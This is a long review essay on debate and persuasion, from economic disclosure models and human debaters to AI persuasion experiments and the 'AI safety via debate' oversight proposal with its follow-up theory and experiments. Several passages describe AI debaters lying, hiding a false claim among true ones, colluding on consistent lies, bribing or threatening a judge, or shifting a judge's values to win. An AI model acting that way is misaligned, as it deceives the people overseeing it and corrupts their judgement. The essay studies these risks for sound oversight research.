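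Competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sceptical and well informed. Suppose a town council knows that the airport's director wants his expansion plan approved and that he has five reports on towns that expanded their airports. If he shows three favourable reports, the council assumes that the other two are unfavourable, because he gains nothing by hiding a favourable report and can't make an unfavourable one look favourable. But the council has to know what he wants and how many reports he has. A council that judged only by the reports it saw would count three in favour and none against.

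A second speaker doesn't always help such a council. A building firm hoping to win the contract would have the same reason as the director to keep quiet about the failures. *Competition in Persuasion*, by Gentzkow and Kamenica, summarizes Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one speaker must want the truth known, whatever it is.

Speakers with opposed interests meet this condition. Suppose the council is about to approve the expansion but would reject it with full information. A residents' group that wants a rejection has a reason to present all the facts. If the council is about to reject a plan it would approve with full information, the director has a reason to present them. The council doesn't need to know anyone's motives, because the side that a mistake would hurt will correct it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can also make up for a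 decision-maker's lack of sophistication when she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

This argument assumes that the side with a reason to correct a mistake knows the relevant facts and can prove them, and that the council has time to listen and can follow the proof. A residents' group that has never seen the director's reports couldn't make the correction. Opponents may also both want to avoid mentioning something, as when two rival parties plan to raise the same tax. In this theory, a good decision is the one that the listener would make with full information, given her own aims. So even when all the conditions hold, two residents who value quiet differently could vote on opposite sides after the same debate and both count as having decided well.

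### When there is time for only two arguments

The listener often can't hear everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for the rules that would help her most when this happens. In their example, a question has five equally important aspects, each favouring one side or the other, and the listener wants to choose the side that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, can't lie, and present only points in their own favour.

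In the airport case, the aspects could be five similar towns that have expanded their airports. The council wants to approve the plan if jobs came to at least three of them, but it has time to hear about only two. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of success and failure, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead to a wrong decision.

Suppose only the director speaks, and the council approves the plan if he can cite any two successes. The council will be wrong in all ten patterns with exactly two successes. It does better if it numbers the towns and requires two successes from towns 1, 2 and 3 or two from towns 4 and 5. Any three successes include such a pair, so the council never wrongly rejects the plan. It wrongly approves the plan in only four patterns, and no other rule for a single speaker does better.

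If both sides speak at the same time and cite one town each, the best rule gives the wrong decision in five patterns. If the director speaks first and the residents' group answers, the best rules reduce this to three. One of them is:

| Director cites a success in | The group wins only if it can cite a failure in |
|---|---|
| Town 1 | Town 2 |
| Town 2 | Town 3 or 5 |
| Town 3 | Town 4 |
| Town 4 | Town 2 or 5 |
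| Town 5 | Town 1 or 4 |

For example, if towns 2, 3 and 5 succeeded, the director cites town 2 and the group has no valid answer. The rule fails when the only successes are towns 1 and 2 or towns 3 and 4, because the director wins with two successes. It also fails when the successes are towns 1, 3 and 5, because the group can answer whichever one he cites.

Under this rule, a failure in either town 1 or town 3 doesn't answer a success in the other, so whoever speaks first wins that exchange, although the two towns are equally good evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule has at least one pair like this, because the council can also learn from an answer what the speaker couldn't say. If the group answers town 1 with town 3, the council can infer that town 2 was a success, since the group would otherwise have cited it. The director then has two successes and needs one more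 from towns 4 and 5, which he has with probability 3/4.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people already judge replies in this way. They asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown a decline in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 per cent. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78 per cent of another 62 students chose Brussels. Because the students may have thought that nearby cities have similar schools, the researchers asked 58 others about television schedules, where an expert had compared two channels on each weekday. About 69 per cent thought that a favourable report on Wednesday answered an unfavourable one on Tuesday better than a favourable report on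 Thursday did. These small surveys measured which reply people expected to work, without testing the replies on listeners.

Ordinary ideas of relevance may also be too crude to help. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a rule that a speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. That rule gives the wrong result in seven patterns, while the best rule with one speaker does so in four. So a second speaker can make decisions worse if the listener judges the replies badly.

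A different format would avoid mistakes. The director names three towns as successes, and the group wins if it can show that one of them failed. If there were at least three successes, he can name three safely, and if there were fewer, any three he names will include a failure. The council needs to check only one piece of evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because they were studying arguments and counterarguments, and in this format the director only makes claims, without proving them.

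### Debaters come to believe their own side

All these models assume the speakers know the truth and use it to win, but debating may change the speakers' beliefs too. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organizers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a topical motion. Because the assignment is random, the debaters' earlier opinions are a poor explanation for any disagreement about the facts between the two sides afterwards.

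The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in their position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they remained after both sides had exchanged arguments for an hour, and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers. Because the debaters were paid for accuracy, their answers probably reflected what they believed and weren't just a continuation of their role.

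These outcomes measure belief. Suppose the motion is to expand the airport, and every debater starts out thinking there is a 0.4 chance that the expansion will bring jobs. If those in favour move to 0.45 and those against move to 0.35, they now disagree about a fact because they were randomly assigned to different sides. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the debaters are trying to win rather than reporting their honest probabilities, and each side has good reason to discount what the other says.

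The debaters may have persuaded themselves because they wanted to be convincing. They may also have spent their preparation thinking of arguments for one side and failed to allow for the arguments they hadn't looked for. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a blog post by two of the researchers, describes an earlier laboratory experiment that supports the first explanation. Participants took an intelligence-related test and bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others became more confident about their performance. When the researchers raised people's confidence experimentally, they also became more persuasive, through their manner as well as their words.

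This makes sincerity a poor guide for listeners. The resident might trust the advocate who seems to believe his own case, but that advocate may believe it only because he drew that side. His opponent may be equally sincere for the same reason.

It's less clear whether debaters' preferences also change. An earlier version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), covered two competitions and reported that debaters' attitudes shifted too, and that they became more willing to donate to charities whose goals matched their side of the motion. The abstract of the 2022 article reports self-persuasion only in factual beliefs and confidence, so the evidence on attitudes deserves less weight.

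A donation could reflect a change in what a debater believes or in what she cares about. Someone who has just argued for more foreign aid may care more about poor people abroad, or she may care as much as before but have convinced herself that aid works. Researchers could compare the two explanations by telling debaters on both sides exactly what each donation would achieve. The competitions provide good evidence that arguing a case changes what people believe, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they care about, as the ideal of public debate that Elster describes would require.

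### Televised debates and the vote

Election debates have the structure that Milgrom and Roberts describe, in which opposed speakers address an audience that makes the decision. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries since 1952, with 253,000 observations. Before the election, each respondent said how they intended to vote, and afterwards they reported how they had voted. Some were first interviewed months before the election and others only days before.

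The researchers could therefore see when people settled on their final choice. For example, if 70 per cent of people interviewed two months before an election vote as they said they would, and 90 per cent of those interviewed just before it do, about 20 per cent made up their minds in between. Across the elections, between 17 and 29 per cent of people made up their minds in the last two months.

Le Pennec and Pons estimated the effect of 56 televised debates by comparing people interviewed in the days just before each one with people interviewed in the days just after. If a debate had helped people decide, the second group should have been closer to their final vote, but the study found no such effect. Le Pennec and Pons suggest that voters are influenced more by what they learn from the media, activists and other citizens over the whole campaign.

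Unlike a comparison of poll results, the method can detect changes that cancel out. If a debate had moved as many people to one candidate as to the other, the polls would have stayed level, but individual voters would still have got closer to their final choice. The estimate is an average, so a debate that changed few minds, or one that mattered in a single close election, would still be hard to detect. The interviews also include people who didn't watch.

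A vote is behaviour that reveals a policy preference, in this case a ranking of candidates. The surveys also give some idea of why votes changed during campaigns. People who changed their vote also tended to change their beliefs about the candidates and their view of which issues mattered most. But their opinions on the issues, which Le Pennec and Pons call policy preferences, remained very stable.

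Changes in beliefs about candidates fit the view that people learn new facts but keep their aims. Changes in how voters rank issues are harder to classify. A voter who decides that crime matters more than taxes may have learned that crime is rising. Or she may have already known that and only now begun to give it weight, as in Dietrich and List's account of how a property comes to matter to a person. The surveys don't show that a debate caused the change in either case.

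### Persuading one listener without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments measuring how far skilled speakers can move a listener when no opponent argues the other side. The experiments matched people in the United Kingdom with either a human persuader or an AI system. The listeners rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group talked with an AI about something other than politics.

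The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for a second round. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at points in their own conversations.

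| Persuader | Increase in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Of the listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The ratings measure policy preferences. The researchers didn't ask listeners how likely they thought particular consequences were, so we can only infer what role beliefs played.

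The AI may have been more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims were also more persuasive.

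One would expect this if listeners changed their beliefs. But the claims didn't have to be true to persuade them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also nearly as likely to think a persuader had lied when the claims were accurate as when they weren't. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim added something, whether a longer list was more likely to include an argument that appealed to the listener, or whether people took a long list as a sign of a strong case. If an argument on the list made someone care about a new consideration, her basic preference might have changed as well.

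Most of the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, open questions or the listener's values than on facts. Their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is some evidence against the idea that appealing to values wins people over more easily, though the persuaders chose their own approach and described it afterwards.

In these conversations, only one speaker addresses the listener. Some of the speaker's statements are false, and the listener may not allow for what the speaker leaves out, so Milgrom and Roberts's argument gives no reason to expect good decisions. An informed opponent might have exposed the false claims, but no listener heard both sides, so the experiments can't show how much that would have reduced the effect.

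A further experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so someone who already cared about children could have given more because she now thought her money would do more good.

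The facts may not explain the whole difference. Listeners also rated the AI higher for helping them plan how to donate, getting them to commit step by step, and affecting their emotions. These ratings may partly reflect a general impression of having been convinced. The stakes were also low, and someone who gives away an unexpected 50 pence may not support higher taxes to pay for foreign aid.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who had discussed policies, typically ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser donated detectably more of it than the control group.

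## What AI debate is designed to change in its judge

In those persuasion experiments, each listener heard one AI system and no opponent. In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, whose verdict is used to train them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

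Developers often train an AI system by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding it for the highly rated ones. This stops working when the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good. But if two strong players finish the game from that position, she can count the score and see who won. Irving and colleagues hope that debate can make hard questions easy to judge in the same way.

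### How the game works

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system won. Her instructions might be to choose the one that told her the most useful true thing.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

Each AI system chooses its own answer, unlike debaters in a competition, who are assigned sides, and both systems may choose the same one. To win, a system has to refute only one of its opponent's points, just as one failed town was enough to defeat the director in one of Glazer and Rubinstein's formats. A system loses if it switches to another line of argument. These rules keep debates short because the judge follows one chain of points and counterpoints instead of hearing everything relevant to the question.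 If both systems choose their strongest replies, the outcome of that chain is evidence of how the others would have ended.

The method assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. If it is, a system that lies will probably lose, and the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Developers would look for that strategy through *self-play*, in which a model debates a copy of itself many times and adjusts towards whatever wins. After training, people could ask the model for an answer without holding a debate.

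### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what is practical.

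The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer unaided. NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check a supplied proof that the answer is yes. For example, nobody knows a fast way to factor a very large number, but anyone given a factor can check it by division. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

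Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, that reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements, then answers yes or no. Which questions *H* can decide depends on whose statements it reads.

| Who speaks | When the right answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H* finds the answer alone | P |
| One system | The system can supply a proof that *H* accepts | NP |
| Two systems, one statement each | The claimant can make a statement that no reply defeats | Σ₂P |
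| Two systems, with more turns for longer questions | The claimant can win whatever its opponent says | PSPACE |

In the last row, the claimant can win if

there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

where the claimant chooses the statements *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on, and its opponent chooses *x*₁, *x*₃ and so on. According to a standard theorem, every question in PSPACE has this form for some polynomial-time *H* and a polynomial number of statements. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge before whom perfectly played debates give the right answer.

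Counting prime numbers illustrates this. Suppose a claimant says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The claimant has to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and the challenger then picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Claimed primes | Claimed split | True split | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
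| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so the claimant loses. Putting the error somewhere else wouldn't have helped, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. A truthful claimant can give the true split every time, so the challenger can't win. With numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, the debate would take 100 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number.

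Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge has limited time but never makes a mistake.

### A judge with fixed standards

The judge in the prime-counting debate changes her beliefs. At the start she doesn't know whether there are six or seven primes, and at the end she knows that seven is wrong. Her test for whether a number is prime stays the same, because *H* is a fixed function.

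Such a function can include values. If two systems debate the airport expansion, they might narrow their disagreement to whether ten new jobs would make up for a certain amount of noise over the resident's house. *H* could contain her answer, just as it contains the answer for 15. The debate would then apply her values to a plan too complicated for her to assess alone.

The proof can't represent a change in those values. If *H* were defined so that it returns no after a dry summary of the plan and yes after a moving speech about unemployed neighbours, the proof would treat the speech as just another input, and *H*'s output at the end of a perfectly played debate would be correct by definition. The proof has only one function, but describing a resident whose weight on quiet falls from 5 to 3 requires one function for her old values, another for her new ones, and a reason to trust one over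 the other.

The same was true of the small experiment in the 2018 paper, where the judge was an image classifier that the researchers trained in advance and kept fixed while the debaters tried to convince it. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models a person and an AI system as two players in a game, describes the human in AI debate as a passive judge.

### Whether later theories let the judge change

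Later work has relaxed other assumptions of the original proof. To expose a lie, an honest system might have needed far more computing power than it had. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, the claimant writes out all its reasoning, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

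The model treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question. In part of the paper, the oracle's answers may vary at random, because people disagree. Suppose a system reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes one study as flawed. It has to predict what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If the other system objects, researchers ask the raters, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

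Randomness of this kind can represent raters with different standards, but not a rater whose standards change because of an argument. The paper's results apply to any solution that people could verify through very extensive reflection, but in the model this reflection consists of many questions to the same oracle, so it can't lead a person to revise the standards behind her answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

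A dishonest system can also hide a false claim among many true ones. For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The system could still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains an actual factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which.

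*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by having the second system estimate probabilities instead of looking for the error. If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither system can identify it, the estimator gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover earns a reward only by finding an estimate that is too high or too low. It will usually pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by just 0.1, so its reward will be small.

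But a correct argument can also fail if small changes in the probabilities of its parts would change its conclusion. A finding that two thirds of studies support a drug is less likely to fail this way, because at least half would still support it if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version defined this condition. The protocol consults human judgement only in the last round, and again treats it as a fixed oracle.

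Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, pay more attention to what the judge believes. In their main example, the debaters reveal facts, the judge updates her probabilities by Bayes's rule, and the debater whose answer is closer to her final belief does better. Suppose the expansion will bring jobs if and only if four independent conditions hold, each with a probability of 0.5. All four do hold, but each side may reveal only three facts. The honest side reveals that three of the conditions hold and its opponent reveals irrelevant facts, so the judge ends up giving the jobs a probability of 0.5 when the correct answer is 1. With one more turn, the honest side could have revealed the fourth condition and brought her to 1.

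In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge is a parameter of the game, and her preferences are facts to discover. When the question is which restaurant to visit, the best answer is the one that would leave the diner least dissatisfied, and she can find out more by comparing menus. A defender of fixed preferences would similarly say that Ruth learned at the meeting how much the noise would bother her. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying judges who start with biased beliefs, but their model has no judge whose tastes change during the debate.

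Theoretical work from 2026 mostly keeps this assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also represents human judgement as an oracle, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read to reach the right answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person questioning a single AI system, allows for mistakes by the person, but its guarantees depend on a limit to how often she carries out a check incorrectly in each round. Making such a mistake means misapplying a standard, which is different from adopting a new standard because her values have changed.

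### Whose values count, before or after reflection

These models fit a reading of AI debate in which the judge's values are fixed and the debaters supply the facts and reasoning she lacks. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes research on overseeing powerful AI as assuming that our true preferences are encoded by a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI system. The function might, for example, take the current state of the world and return the action we would want, which could require planning far ahead. If the resident's weight on quiet is 5, she will learn from a good debate how likely the jobs are and how loud the planes will be, but her weight on quiet will stay at 5. This reading applies to the judge the view that discussion changes beliefs but not ends.

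Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, set a more ambitious goal. They define human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. People's immediate answers may be wrong because they lack knowledge or time, or because they have cognitive and ethical biases. Irving and Askell therefore want an AI system to act on the answer a person would give if she had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding her biases. They describe debate as an attempt to approximate that answer.

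They call this state *reflective equilibrium*. Philosophers generally use the term for the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after full reflection. Someone might reach it by dropping a principle with unacceptable results, or a judgement that she can't reconcile with her principles.

More knowledge and time could correct many of a judge's answers without changing her basic preferences, but correcting an ethical bias can require changing them. Suppose the resident knows exactly how much sleep people on her street and in the next town would lose, and still counts an hour of her neighbours' sleep as worth three hours of a stranger's. More facts about the noise won't lead her to reject that ratio. If she would reject it on reflection, a debate that approximates reflective equilibrium has to bring her to do so. The 2018 paper had already raised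 the question of whether people could be persuaded to give up mistaken moral sentiments.

A debate can therefore go well on one reading and badly on the other. Suppose a debater wins by getting the resident to lower her weight on quiet from 5 to 3. The verdict is the same on either reading. If the standard is her original values, the debater has moved her away from it. If the standard is what she would think after full reflection, the debate may have corrected a mistake or created one, depending on the weight she would then give to quiet.

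Nobody can observe what the judge would think after unlimited reflection, and Irving and Askell are unsure whether this idea is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who objects to picturing people as perfectly rational agents inside error-prone psychological shells. They reply that debate doesn't need people to have consistent values, because two systems can try to convince a judge who relies on intuition and emotion. This explains how a debate could take place, but trusting its result would require a separate reason.

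### Amplifying the judge

Irving and Askell expect debate to make a good judge better and a bad judge worse. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could reach an unbiased verdict. A judge who enjoys having her bias confirmed would reward the system that confirms it, so the best strategy might be to mislead her. They suggest that debate may work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. Condorcet's theorem has a similar threshold, where each voter has an even chance of being right.

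They call the threshold an intuition. The threshold may differ from question to question, and debate may neither clearly work nor clearly fail across a wide middle range. A judge could also be above the threshold for facts and below it for values. The resident, for example, may be good at spotting a weak forecast but easily flattered into thinking her own street deserves special treatment.

Irving and Askell suggest testing whether adding a few steps of debate to hiring decisions reduces racial bias. The test would build on an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 CVs to employers, some under names that sounded white and others under names that sounded African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply, even when the CVs were otherwise identical. Researchers wouldn't need to know whom an employer should hire, only that the name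 shouldn't affect the choice. But a smaller bias wouldn't show whether an employer had stopped believing that a name predicts performance or stopped preferring white applicants.

Irving and Askell also expect some disagreements about right and wrong, both between individuals and cultures, to survive any amount of reflection. They think an AI system should then choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the question for people to deliberate on further. If neither is possible, they think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. They admit that it isn't always available. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. The 2018 game allows such caution by letting a system answer that a question is too hard to settle, if it can defend this answer against its opponent.

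Doing nothing may be safe, but it favors whoever prefers things as they are. If two residents agree on the facts but would still disagree about the expansion after full reflection, doing nothing gives the one who opposed it the outcome they wanted. This fallback makes most sense when a wrong action could be catastrophic and a delay would do little harm. Irving and Askell have such cases in mind, but most public policy disputes don't meet those conditions.

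### What the holiday debaters argue about

Both papers explain the game with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. In one version, the system arguing for Alaska objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Irving and Askell add a second version about the weather, and Bali wins in both.

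| Statement | What it asserts | What it appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| The passport won't arrive in time | Bali isn't available | Nothing beyond the fact |
| Expedited service takes two weeks | Bali is available after all | Nothing beyond the fact |
| "Bali is way too hot" | Bali's temperature | The judge's existing dislike of heat |
| "You prefer too hot to too cold" | A fact about the judge's tastes | Her existing ranking of heat and cold |
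| Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer | Alaska's summer temperature | Her existing liking for mild weather |
| "It's January" | The date | Nothing beyond the fact |

The judge's policy preference may change from Bali to Alaska and back as she reads, but the debaters don't ask her to want anything new. Even "You prefer too hot to too cold" is a claim about her existing preferences, which could be false and which she is well placed to check. A system arguing for a new basic preference would have to say something like "You should care less about the weather and more about the emissions from your flight," and the published examples contain no such statement.

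Some replies in Irving and Askell's larger diagram of possible arguments are harder to classify. When one system brings up a business call at an awkward hour, the other can answer that this is insignificant. It may be reporting how little such things matter to the judge, or urging her to give them less weight. A reminder can also make a property salient, in Dietrich and List's terms, without giving the judge any new information. She has always known that she hates jet lag, but if she had not been thinking about it, a mention of long flights could make it affect her decision.

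The holiday example therefore fits the first reading much better than the second. It shows how two systems could help a judge act on her existing tastes, but not how they would correct a value she ought to revise.

### What training takes from the debate

The debaters don't bargain with each other, because one's gain is the other's loss and no deal could benefit both. The 2018 paper considers rewarding both systems when both seem honest, but warns that they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting deal as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". The game also gives the systems nothing to offer the judge. A system might still try to bribe or threaten her, which could work even if it couldn't carry out the promise or threat, as long as she believed it. Kovařík and Carey leave such tactics out of their model and treat them as a way for debate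 to fail.

Training needs a verdict from the judge. The winning system gets a reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to the win more likely. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and using its predictions for most debates. The judge doesn't need to remember what she learned or keep her new opinion, since losing either later makes no difference to the reward. In research on citizen deliberation, by contrast, a change that fades within months casts doubt on whether people really reconsidered.

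This creates a risk that has no close counterpart in a public meeting. Suppose a system wins by making the resident care less about quiet, but the next morning she cares about it as much as before. Training has already rewarded the system for recommending the expansion and for the appeal that worked on her. Like a vote, her verdict also doesn't show whether it was her belief or her basic preference that changed.

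Lechner and colleagues studied how much damage occasional wrong verdicts could do. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it from her verdicts. Any verdict that departs from that standard counts as an error, so one that reflected a temporary change of mind would too. In ordinary online learning, a system makes a series of predictions and is told the correct answer after each. If *k* of those answers are wrong, the system makes about *k* extra mistakes over a long run. For debate, they construct cases in which a system would make at most *d* mistakes with perfect verdicts, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. Each wrong verdict therefore does more damage when the problem is harder to learn.

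These are worst cases for debaters that cooperate to learn what the judge wants, so they don't predict how often real training would fail. Opposition between the debaters can also cause problems. In another constructed example, the judge never errs, yet opposed debaters give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

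## Experiments on AI debates with known answers

Researchers can tell whether a debate led its judge to the right answer only if they already know the answer. They therefore use questions such as what happened in a story or whether a scientific claim is true. They also choose judges who know less than the debaters. They usually assign each debater an answer, so one has to defend a wrong answer, whereas Irving, Christiano and Amodei let each debater choose its own.

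Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training by human ratings, in which an AI system learns only to sound truthful. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, everyday use of AI has the same structure, because a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

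### Judges who couldn't read the text

The first experiments used human debaters and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text argued for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Their arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text choose between the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

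Michael and colleagues held longer debates, mostly between members of New York University's debate team. The judge hadn't read the science fiction story in question, but the debaters could show her short quotes that she knew were genuine. She could question them and decide when to stop. At the end she gave a probability for each answer, and her score was

log₂(probability she gave the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

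Under this rule, a judge gets the best expected score by reporting her true confidence. Before any penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 80 per cent sure has an expected score of −0.72 if she reports 80 per cent, but −0.92 if she reports 95 per cent. The method therefore measures her beliefs more directly than a vote would.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. In about half of the consultancies that misled the judge, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46 per cent of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had missed a good argument or quote. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful debaters would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But when GPT-4, then a leading language model, replaced the human debaters, they found no difference in accuracy between the two methods.

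*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found that debates between AI systems could also beat consultancy on questions of this kind, again with judges who couldn't see the text.

Hiding the text from the judge makes debate look more effective than it otherwise would. Judges who haven't read the story have almost no evidence at the start, and in 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being correct. Each genuine quote then gives the judge evidence she couldn't otherwise get. Her accuracy may rise because two people are searching the story for her, even if she is no better at spotting a bad argument. A highly capable AI system would also reason better than its judge, and quotes can't make up for that difference.

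Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the hidden text mattered by using AI judges on nine tasks. Three had a text hidden from the judges, and six did not, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but no better than judges who could read the text. On the other six, debate helped them slightly or not at all.

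Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably easy to beat. The researchers make half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right only half the time. If a real adviser were right 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always agreed with the adviser would be too.

In another version, the AI system chose its own answer, which is closer to the original proposal. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge did slightly worse when the system had chosen correctly but much better when it hadn't. This is better evidence for debate, because a training method should avoid rewarding a system's own mistakes.

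### Judges who start with opposed beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half sceptical of it. Participants judged claims such as whether home-made cloth masks block less virus than surgical masks. Before and after three rounds with AI debaters or an AI consultant, each person said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

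| Judges | Accuracy with debate, before and after (%) | Accuracy with consultancy, before and after (%) | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2, 71.1 | 63.4, 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0, 69.0 | 59.3, 64.3 | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2, 70.1 | 61.4, 60.0 | 10.1 |

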